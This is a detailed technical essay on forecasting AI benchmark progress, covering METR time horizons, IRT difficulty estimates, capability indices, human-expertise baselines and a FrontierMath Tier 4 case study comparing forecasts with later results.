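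The difference matters for forecasts. If the length of tasks that models can complete starts at two hours and doubles every six months, models would reach a month of work (167 hours) in a little over three years. If it starts at 320 minutes and doubles every 89 days, they would reach it in about 15 months.

METR's January figures were somewhat too high. In March 2026, METR corrected a penalty in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes. METR also tried to correct for noise in the human times, since the longest times in a noisy set are probably overestimates. One method suggested a further reduction of about 30% for frontier models, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Together, the 20% and 30% reductions would put Opus 4.5's horizon at about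 three hours, not far from BRIDGE's estimate of two hours.

BRIDGE may underestimate the horizon because it predicts log human time from task difficulty. METR's horizon is based on how often a model succeeds on tasks of a given human length. To match that definition, we'd predict difficulty from log time and then invert the line, as in Nguyen and Fithian's three steps. BRIDGE's regression is right for estimating how long a task takes people, but it gives a flatter line because some tasks are hard for models for reasons other than length. With an R² of 0.81, the inverted line would multiply human time by 2.74 per unit of difficulty instead of 2.26. The same growth in ability would then double the horizon in just under five months instead of six, and the frontier horizon would also be longer.

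The frontier estimate also relies on little data. BRIDGE's results for Claude Opus 4.5 come only from SWE-bench Verified, where most repairs have a predicted time between a minute and an hour. Such short repairs are weak evidence of whether a model's horizon is two hours or five.

### From index values to time horizons

Capability indices can use the same anchor, but for models rather than tasks. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of these models and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The result is

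time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the paper's scale. An increase of 0.19 units doubles the horizon. For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5, with 2.65, about 3 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5 were 138 minutes on its old suite and 214 on the new one, so the formula is roughly right for both models.

The combined score generally predicted horizons better than single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted worse than guessing the average horizon. This poor result is another reason for caution about BRIDGE's frontier estimate, although BRIDGE uses results on individual repairs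 rather than the average score.

As with the correlations between benchmarks, part of the high R² comes from models improving over the years, so there is less reason to trust the formula for comparing two models released in the same month.

The paper's main text reports that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units per year, which "roughly corresponds to a time horizon doubling time of around 5 months", but the same conversion in a footnote gives about 4 months. The footnote's arithmetic is correct, since growth of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6 in a year. The 95% interval for the growth rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units per year, which gives doubling times from 5.0 down to 3.4 months, so the main text's 5 months is at the slow end of the range.

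Units can cause larger discrepancies. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a horizon of 17 weeks. At 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Their figure makes sense if a week means 168 hours and the unrounded capability is closer to 4.5. Someone who read "17 weeks" as ordinary working weeks would underestimate the projected horizon by a factor of four.

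Difficulty and capability share a scale, so a benchmark's difficulty can also go into the formula. The result is the METR horizon of a model that would score 50% on the benchmark, not the time people need to answer its questions. For WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0, the result is 0.6 seconds, less than most people need to read one of its sentences. BRIDGE is better suited to estimating how long a task takes people because its line is based on the human times of individual tasks.

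### Placing people on the machine scale

Expertise is the other common anchor. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were AI models. The team collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them by level of expertise, and estimated a capability for each group:

| Group | Estimated capability | Some of the scores behind it |
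|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Crowd workers: 34.5% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | People with or studying for PhDs in other fields: 21.9% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | PhD-level specialists: 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Several teams' combined solutions: 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performers | 4.53 | A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad: 90% on MATH Level 5 |

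The order is as expected. Domain experts match Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, at 2.81, is between individual experts and committees. By these estimates, frontier models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025.

This order appeared only after the team removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including the first ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and SimpleBench, which uses everyday reasoning questions that are easy for people. With all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

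The reversal happened because the groups took different tests. Most scores for skilled generalists come from hard science and mathematics tests, while most scores for average people come from common-sense benchmarks, such as SimpleBench (83.7%) and VPCT (100%), which tests predicting how objects in a picture will move. Models did poorly on the common-sense benchmarks, so the fit assigns these benchmarks a high difficulty and assigns a very high capability to anyone who does well on them. The data had no expert scores on VPCT, where experts would presumably have done as well as average people did.

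The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab checked this explanation by filling in missing scores. Wherever average people had scored above 90%, the team assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should. The team thinks missing data probably explains the rest of the problem too, because average people have no scores on the hardest benchmarks.

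More data could probably correct the order among people, but not the comparison between people and models. A model that beats crowd workers on MMLU but loses to them on SimpleBench would need to be both above and below them on a single axis. The fitted result is a compromise that depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the data. Adding more common-sense tests raises people relative to models, and adding more science tests lowers them.

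Removing the eight benchmarks avoids this contradiction because human and machine difficulty roughly agree on the rest. The sensible order is therefore partly a result of the selection, so it isn't evidence that people and models share one axis of difficulty. The claim that models passed domain experts in 2025 applies to the 30 remaining benchmarks, most of which are technical or scientific.

Even on those benchmarks, the human levels are imprecise. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives. One score for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science PhD student. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators, and one of the two committee scores is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, not a test result. Such problems are common. *Position* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines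 in AI evaluations against a checklist and found shortcomings in how researchers collect them.

The top level is especially uncertain because it rests on only two scores, the medallist's and one player's 90% on GeoBench, the picture-locating test. Neither score measures what the best people can do in biology or network intrusion, so a forecaster can't use 4.53 as the level at which AI would match the best human attackers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also warns that a model with expert-level scores can't necessarily replace an expert, because real work involves ambiguity and long stretches of judgment that benchmarks leave out.

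## Estimating difficulty for tasks no model has solved

Capability indices tend to rate new benchmarks as too hard, but a few successes at least give the fit something to work with. When every model fails a task, the data provide only a lower bound on its difficulty. Suppose three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 each attempt a task once, and all fail. In the Rasch model, the chance of this result is the product of the three chances of failure:

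(1 − σ(0 − *b*)) × (1 − σ(1 − *b*)) × (1 − σ(2 − *b*))

| Difficulty *b* | Chance that all three models fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 6 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.95% |

The chance of three failures keeps rising with the difficulty *b*, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. We can reject difficulties below about 0.6, which would produce three failures less than 5% of the time, but a difficulty of 1,000 fits the data even better than one of 10.

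A prior makes the difficulty estimate finite. With a bell-curve prior centred on 0, the most probable difficulty is 1.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 3.2 if it is 3, and 5.3 if it is 10. The models' results are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Under the narrowest prior, the best model already has better than even odds of solving the task. If its ability rose by one point a year, it would reach even odds in a little over a year under the middle prior and in more than three years under the widest.

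More failures only raise the lower bound on a task's difficulty. If the model with ability 2 failed 100 independent attempts, we could reject difficulties below about 5.5, but a difficulty of 20 would still fit the results better than one of 8. One success in those 100 attempts would help much more, because it would give a finite difficulty estimate, about 6.6.

In the four-parameter model, failure can result from either high difficulty or a low ceiling on the chance of success, so the response matrix can't distinguish a very hard task from one with a broken test.

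Researchers often leave out unsolved tasks, as Liu and colleagues did with Cybench, although these are the tasks forecasters usually ask about. To place such a task on the difficulty scale, we need information from outside the response matrix.

### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, wanted to avoid running dozens of models on every new question. They learn how difficulty depends on a question's text, so their method can produce an estimate for a question that no model has answered. They used results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. The procedure is as follows:

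1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of each question.
2. Feed the text to Llama 3 8B and take its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text.
3. Find the weights that turn these numbers into a difficulty, so that the Rasch model best predicts which models passed.
4. Apply the same weights to the embedding of a new question.

Truong and colleagues measure accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. An ordinary Rasch fit had an average AUC of 0.83 on results left out of the fit. For questions left out of training, difficulties predicted from their text did about as well as those estimated from results.

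However, Truong and colleagues removed every question on which all models had the same result, so their method was never trained or tested on an unsolved question.

They suggest, but haven't tested, that a question may be hard for models when its text is unlike their training text. If so, the method should work best for questions that are hard because the material is unfamiliar, and badly for problems that look familiar but are hard to solve. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence to state and resembles a school exercise, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

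Text also leaves out some of what makes an item hard. When Zhou and colleagues replaced item identifiers with text embeddings in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.83. They argue that questions with similar meanings can behave differently as test items. The comparison favours identifiers because the network had already seen other models' results on the same items, and an identifier carries no information about a new item.

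### Adding features of tasks and agents

The text of a coding task may be a poor guide to how hard the task is. A one-line bug report, for example, can require changes across a large codebase. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the state of the code, the tests that check the repair, and the reference solution to estimate difficulty. It covers SWE-bench Verified and three harder or more varied benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) and GSO (making programs run faster).

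They describe each task with an embedding of the task and its solution and with 15 ratings, such as how complex the fix is, how much specialist knowledge it needs, and how easily someone could verify it. Claude Opus 4.6 gives most of the ratings, and a GPT-5.4 agent explores the code to give the rest. They fit an ordinary IRT model to estimate the tasks' difficulties, then train a linear regression to predict those difficulties from the embedding and ratings.

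Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − *b*)

This method can combine leaderboards that share few agents, because the same models and scaffolds often appear in different pairings. It can't predict results for a model or scaffold missing from the data.

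The table compares the best predictor with two reference points. The baseline uses only past success rates and ignores differences between tasks. The upper limit is an IRT fit to data that includes the held-out results.

| What the researchers held out | Baseline AUC | Best predictor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
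| Some tasks from GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Some tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The features close between a third and just over half of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for a whole new benchmark "a coarse first estimate".

Including a task's solution improves the predictions, but forecasters may not have one. On SWE-bench Verified, embedding the problem statement alone, as Truong and colleagues do, gave an AUC of 0.76, and adding the solution raised it to 0.82. On GSO, using ratings instead of embeddings, adding the solution raised the result from 0.73 to 0.77. A reference solution may exist for a task that people can do but models can't, but there is none for an open research problem.

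The AUC also doesn't measure whether the overall level of difficulty is right. If a method underestimated every difficulty in a new benchmark by three points, the forecast date would change a lot, but the AUC wouldn't change because the tasks and agents would stay in the same order. A similar problem appears when language models rate how hard questions are for people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found, as Li and colleagues did, that models underestimated the difficulty for students, although the best of them ranked 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam moderately well.

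### Rating the demands of a task

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") replaces a single difficulty score with a profile of what a task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It uses 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5+" and three example questions per level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's beliefs, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

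The method has a procedure for tasks and another for models:

1. GPT-4o reads a task and rates it on every rubric. The team did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as natural science, they keep the questions on which no other demand is higher.
3. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time.
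4. They compare the task's demands with the model's abilities. If a task needs level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, they expect it to fail.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. As with a METR time horizon, adding other models to the data doesn't change this number. A task can also get its ratings without any model attempting it.

For more precise predictions, the team trains a random forest for each model. This method averages many decision trees, and here it takes the demand levels and the guessing score as input. Zhou and colleagues compare it with a version of Llama fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text and with a random forest that uses older word embeddings. These are the average AUCs for 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

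| What the researchers held out | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The rubrics predict no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar material, but they predict better on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. Apparently, text features that mark a question as hard in one benchmark can be misleading in another. The team also compared predicted success rates with actual ones, in addition to checking the order of the predictions. On new benchmarks, the rubrics' predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

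The strongest models were harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on random questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models often succeeded, so the data don't show where their success rates would approach zero.

The fitted curves hide this gap because each one includes an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and that point carries half of the total weight in the fit. The real results determine where a weak model's curve crosses 50%, but when a model still passes many level-5 questions, the crossing point depends partly on the artificial point. The artificial point then acts like an IRT prior, producing an estimate that the results alone can't provide.

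### Splitting a task into steps

Testers can estimate a task's difficulty by giving models partial credit for what they achieve before they fail. Even if no model completes a network intrusion, most may find a vulnerable machine and a few may gain access to it. Testers can use this method on multi-step cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in stages.

Ge and colleagues name two IRT models for such scores as possible extensions of their work, the graded response model (1969) and the partial credit model (1982). The partial credit model gives each step its own difficulty, *b*ₖ. Among attempts that score either *k* − 1 or *k* points, the share that score *k* is

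σ(θ − *b*ₖ)

The steps are on the same scale as the models' abilities, and the formula accounts for later steps requiring the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also turned each MLE-bench competition into three separate tasks, but their fit treated a medal and a valid entry as independent results.

Partial credit doesn't remove the lower-bound problem. If models complete the first two of four steps and always fail the third, we can estimate the difficulty of the first two, but we have only a lower bound for the third and no data on the fourth, because no model has reached it.

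Testing each step separately can give a finite estimate for the whole task. Suppose a task has ten equally hard steps, and a model passes each one half the time when it starts from a correct position. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts, so 100 attempts would probably all fail. To complete the task half the time, it would need to pass each step 93% of the time. In the Rasch model, that takes 2.6 more points of ability, so the whole task is 2.6 points harder than its steps.

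This calculation assumes that every step is necessary and that failures are independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than the calculation predicts. So would one whose failures share a cause, since it would tend to pass or fail all the steps together. The whole task may also be harder than the product implies, because an agent attempting it must work out the plan that whoever split the task has already supplied. If any step remains unsolved, we again have only a lower bound on the task's difficulty.

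The size of the difference also depends on what makes the task hard. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as a pass only if all ten answers are right. The exercise is much harder than a single addition, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. Splitting works well for tasks like this, because the parts are easy and errors accumulate. It helps much less if the task depends on one new idea.

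### The return of human judgment

All these methods bring back some human judgment, but they use it differently from the labels Kordi and colleagues tested. A school grade estimates difficulty directly, whereas in ADeLe and *Agent Psychometrics*, people choose what to rate and the models' results determine how much each rating matters. This may explain why these ratings can be useful even though grade levels and expert labels predicted machine-derived difficulty poorly.

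These methods still depend on human choices. Ge and colleagues wrote the rating criteria themselves and chose 15 of 28 candidates. ADeLe's scales draw on theories of human intelligence, and one of its 18 demands is how long a task takes, measured by the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Five people agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but the team acknowledges that the levels have no ground truth. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden".

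A rubric can also miss something that matters only to machines. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on whether it could keep its reasoning between moves, which a rating of the games alone would not have captured. Splitting a task into steps has a similar risk, because a model may solve it in a way that the person who split it didn't consider.

### Beyond the hardest solved tasks

Most of the tests above measure interpolation, because the researchers held out random questions or tasks, which cover about the same range of difficulty as the training data. Holding out a whole benchmark is a stricter test, but its tasks can still overlap in difficulty with those in the other benchmarks. Researchers could test extrapolation directly with existing data. They would hide the results of every model released after some date, train only on tasks that earlier models had solved, predict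 the difficulty of the rest, and compare those predictions with the later models' results.

The tasks available for training may also be far easier than those at the frontier. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Their four-parameter model may account for part of this gap, because it can fit repeated failures with a low ceiling on the probability of success instead of a high difficulty.

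The methods also behave differently outside their training range. A linear regression, which Truong et al. and Ge et al. use, can predict a difficulty higher than any it has seen, if the features still relate to difficulty in the same way. A random forest can't predict a success rate lower than the lowest average among its training examples. ADeLe's rubrics put every task above level 5 in the same category. ADeLe proposes a second set of rubrics that would divide this category into levels from 5 to 10+, but these would need example tasks at those levels and raters who can tell them apart.

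Among tasks with the same predicted difficulty, models tend to solve the easier ones first, so the unsolved ones are harder, on average, than their features suggest. Forecasts of when models will solve these tasks will tend to be too early if they ignore this selection effect, whereas the upward bias for new benchmarks makes index-based forecasts too late.

We can reduce the selection effect by using the predicted difficulty as a prior and updating it with the failures. Ge and colleagues similarly start from an agent's predicted ability and update it after each result. Their starting prediction has an average error of 0.79 points, about the same as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. Suppose a feature-based method predicts a difficulty of 3 with a typical error of 1.5. Updating on the three failures from the start of this section raises the most probable difficulty to 3.6. This is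 a better basis for a forecast than an arbitrary prior centred on 0, but the typical error has to be estimated from tasks that models have solved, and it may be larger for those they haven't.

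## From a difficulty estimate to a forecast date

To turn a difficulty estimate into a date, we also need to know how fast the ability of the best models is rising. The simplest assumption is a straight line, which we can combine with the S-curve behind a capability index:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), with *C* = *C*₀ + *g*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *C*₀ is the ability of the best model at the starting date *t*₀, and *g* is the yearly growth in ability at the frontier. To find the date when the best model will score *p* on a benchmark:

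1. Find the ability that a score of *p* requires. Inverting the S-curve gives *D* + logit(*p*)/α, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%.
2. Subtract today's best ability, *C*₀.
3. Divide the remaining distance by the yearly growth, *g*.

The result is

*t* = *t*₀ + (*D* + logit(*p*)/α − *C*₀)/*g*

An invented benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ability of 2.65, and frontier ability grows by 0.55 units a year. A score of 50% requires an ability of 3.2, which is 0.55 units above GPT-5, so the forecast is one year after GPT-5's release, or August 2026. A score of 80% requires another 1.39/2.5 = 0.55 units, so the forecast is about two years after the release, or August 2027.

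The table shows how these waiting times change with the inputs. The two alternative growth rates are the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval.

| Assumption | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Growth of 0.67 a year | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Growth of 0.45 a year | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Difficulty of 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Slope of 1.25 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An error of 0.2 in the difficulty moves both dates by more than four months, however far away they are. An error in the growth rate matters more for distant benchmarks. With a difficulty of 4.3, the central forecast for 50% would be 3.0 years away, and the growth interval would give a range of 2.5 to 3.7 years. If GPT-5 were 0.1 units above the long-run trend, a forecast that starts from it would be about two months too early.

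In practice, errors in difficulty and slope usually occur together, because the two estimates have to fit models' existing scores. The formula implies that GPT-5 scores 20% on the invented benchmark. If GPT-5 had really scored 20% but the slope were 1.25, the difficulty would have to be 3.75, and both waiting times would double, to 2.0 and 4.0 years.

If the best model has already taken the benchmark and scored *p*₀, the difficulty drops out of the formula:

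*t* − *t*₀ = (logit(*p*) − logit(*p*₀))/(α*g*)

The forecaster then needs only the current score and how fast its log-odds rise. A few past scores on the same benchmark could also show that rate. Ho and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their trend could forecast scores on individual benchmarks, especially those with few results. But they warn that a benchmark may depend on abilities that don't follow the general trend, in which case extrapolating from its own past scores may work better.

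### How steady the growth has been

Ho and colleagues estimated growth from models that set a new record when they came out. The estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

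They also tested the straight line on past data. A line fitted to frontier models up to September 2024 slightly underpredicted ability over the following year, and it underpredicted by more when the older data was included. They chose this cutoff to make the test difficult, because OpenAI was about to introduce reasoning models such as o1. Every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The small error is mildly encouraging given this change in the type of model. But this was a single backtest covering one year, and it tested only the ability forecast, not the difficulty estimates or the dates for particular benchmarks.

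When Ho and colleagues let the growth rate change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Both rates are outside 0.45 to 0.67, the 95% interval for a single average rate, so that interval doesn't give the range of rates a forecaster should expect. The invented benchmark would reach 50% after 1.6 years at the slower rate and after 0.8 years at the faster one.

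Because a change in growth can throw a forecast off this much, it would help to detect one early. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could do this, using simulated data in which the growth rate of ability suddenly doubled. They generated scores for hundreds of models on 30 benchmarks, with each model taking only a quarter of the benchmarks, and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. They counted an acceleration if growth after the bend exceeded growth before it by a set factor. When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, they detected the doubling within two to three months.

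However, the same procedure often detected accelerations that weren't there. In simulations with steady growth, its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If growth doubled in one of every ten periods checked and the procedure caught every doubling, a 38% false-positive rate would mean that only about 23% of its alarms were real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

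In the real data, the break in April 2024 was a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the threshold of 2. But it was found in a dataset that Ho and colleagues had extended to November 2025, so the finding doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the change by the summer of 2024.

Later data from the Epoch Capabilities Index provide another check on the growth rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have abilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, and Epoch AI sets them at 130 and 150 on the index, so one unit of ability equals about 24 index points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. As of September 2026, Epoch estimated growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

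The extrapolation therefore held up well for general ability. Growth was slightly faster than the paper's average but somewhat slower than its rate after the break, which would have given about 16 points. This was only a partial test, because the paper's data already covered more than half of those two years. Epoch had also since changed the benchmarks and the fitting method.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

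Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Two methods fit an S-curve that predicts the score directly, either from a model's release date or from the amount of computation used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-curve, like the crossing-date formula. That measure is either PC-1, the first principal component of the models' scores on the other benchmarks, or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

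For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for frontier models in percentage points:

| Measure of ability | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
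| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that started from the release date improved when they used a measure of ability as an intermediate step. This supports the approach behind the formula, although the differences are based on few frontier models. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

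Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where a score of 1 matches expert performance. They used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings because both were public for nearly all frontier models. For the first two benchmarks, they made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly known agents, whose scores can be much higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

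| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column are for the best agents, except on RE-Bench, and the ranges are 95% intervals. All three intervals extend further after the forecast date than before it. The formula produces the same asymmetry, because halving the growth rate adds more time than doubling it removes. Dates also become imprecise near the top of the S-curve. On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues expected a rise of only three points between January and March 2026, and their interval for the date covers almost two years.

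Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest announced by then. That is about six points below the forecast for January, well within the typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. It may have been too high because their curve rises to 100%, which no agent can reach without cheating if some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions.

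The other two forecasts are harder to score fairly. The 66% forecast for Cybench was based on agents that, according to Pimpale and colleagues, developers had done little to optimize for the benchmark, so a much higher score could come from more optimization as well as from better models. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores for eight models without knowing in detail what software METR had put around them. A later score with different software would test the forecast only loosely.

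### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example for the whole calculation because models went from solving almost none of its problems to almost all of them in little more than a year. It began in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

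On the original problems, Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of problems, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the corrected set's 41 private problems (97.6%).

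Ho and colleagues plot Tier 4's difficulty among the highest in their data but don't print a value. We can reconstruct an estimate that a forecaster might have made in the summer of 2025 by using Grok 4's result on the private problems, of which it solved 1 of 48. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 an index value of 145.9. The difficulty estimate then depends on the assumed slope, and the slopes estimated earlier for ARC-AGI (0.21) and WeirdML (0.08) give a plausible range.

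*A benchmark is a sensor* provides a later estimate, using Epoch's public code to match a score of 50% on Tier 4 to an index value of 161.6 and a score of 95% to 176. These values imply a slope of about 0.20. The table starts from GPT-5, at 150 in August 2025, and assumes growth of 13 points a year.

| Basis for the estimate | Difficulty | Date for 50% | Date for 97.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's score, slope of 0.21 | 164 | September 2026 | January 2028 |
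| Grok 4's score, slope of 0.08 | 194 | December 2028 | mid-2032 |
| Later estimate, slope of 0.20 | 162 | June 2026 | November 2027 |
| What happened | | by June 2026 | September 2026 |

All three forecasts of when the best score would reach 97.6% were more than a year too late. The later difficulty estimate, made with hindsight from models that did much better than Grok 4, gives a forecast of 50% in June 2026. The best score that month was 88%, which the formula doesn't predict until the spring of 2027 using the same estimate.

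#### Errors in difficulty

The forecast dates in the first two rows of the table differ by more than two years for 50% and by more than four years for 97.6%, although both rows fit Grok 4's score equally well. A single solved problem is too little evidence to choose between them. Network errors and timeouts also affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these as wrong, so the score partly reflects the test conditions.

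More data would have reduced this uncertainty, but the forecast for a high score would still depend on the slope. At a slope of 0.20, a score of 97.6% requires 18 points more ability than a score of 50%. If we keep the later difficulty estimate and double the slope, the gap falls to 9 points and the forecast moves to March 2027, which is still about six months late. Individual problems also matter at scores this high. On the corrected set, solving 40 problems instead of 39 corresponds to 3.5 points of ability, or about three months of progress.

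#### Errors in growth

General ability grew about as fast as the paper's trend implied. Using 14 points a year instead of 13 makes the forecast date for 97.6% only two months earlier, September 2027 instead of November, so the general growth rate explains little of the error.

Mathematical ability may have grown much faster than general ability. At a slope of 0.20, the rise from Gemini 3 Pro's 19% to Astra's 97.6% requires a gain of about 25 points in roughly ten months. General growth over the same period would have been about 12 points. Correcting for the errors in the original problems would reduce the 25 points, but probably by no more than three. Either models improved about twice as fast at this kind of mathematics as they did overall, or the benchmark's slope was much steeper than the estimate. Epoch AI does describe a "streak of rapid improvement" in the mathematics of Anthropic's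 models. We can't use Epoch's mathematics index to decide between the two explanations, because Epoch fixes the index's overall pace.

Ho and colleagues warned about this situation in their footnote. A forecaster who had followed Tier 4's own scores might have noticed the faster pace, but would have had to account for changes in how Epoch AI ran the test. In November 2025, for example, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they kept running out, and reran only some recent models.

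#### Flaws in the benchmark

The original problems contained more errors than previously known. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, which five models or model settings had solved. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected Tier 4 had 12 repaired problems and 7 fewer problems than before, so the changes affected 19 of the original 50.

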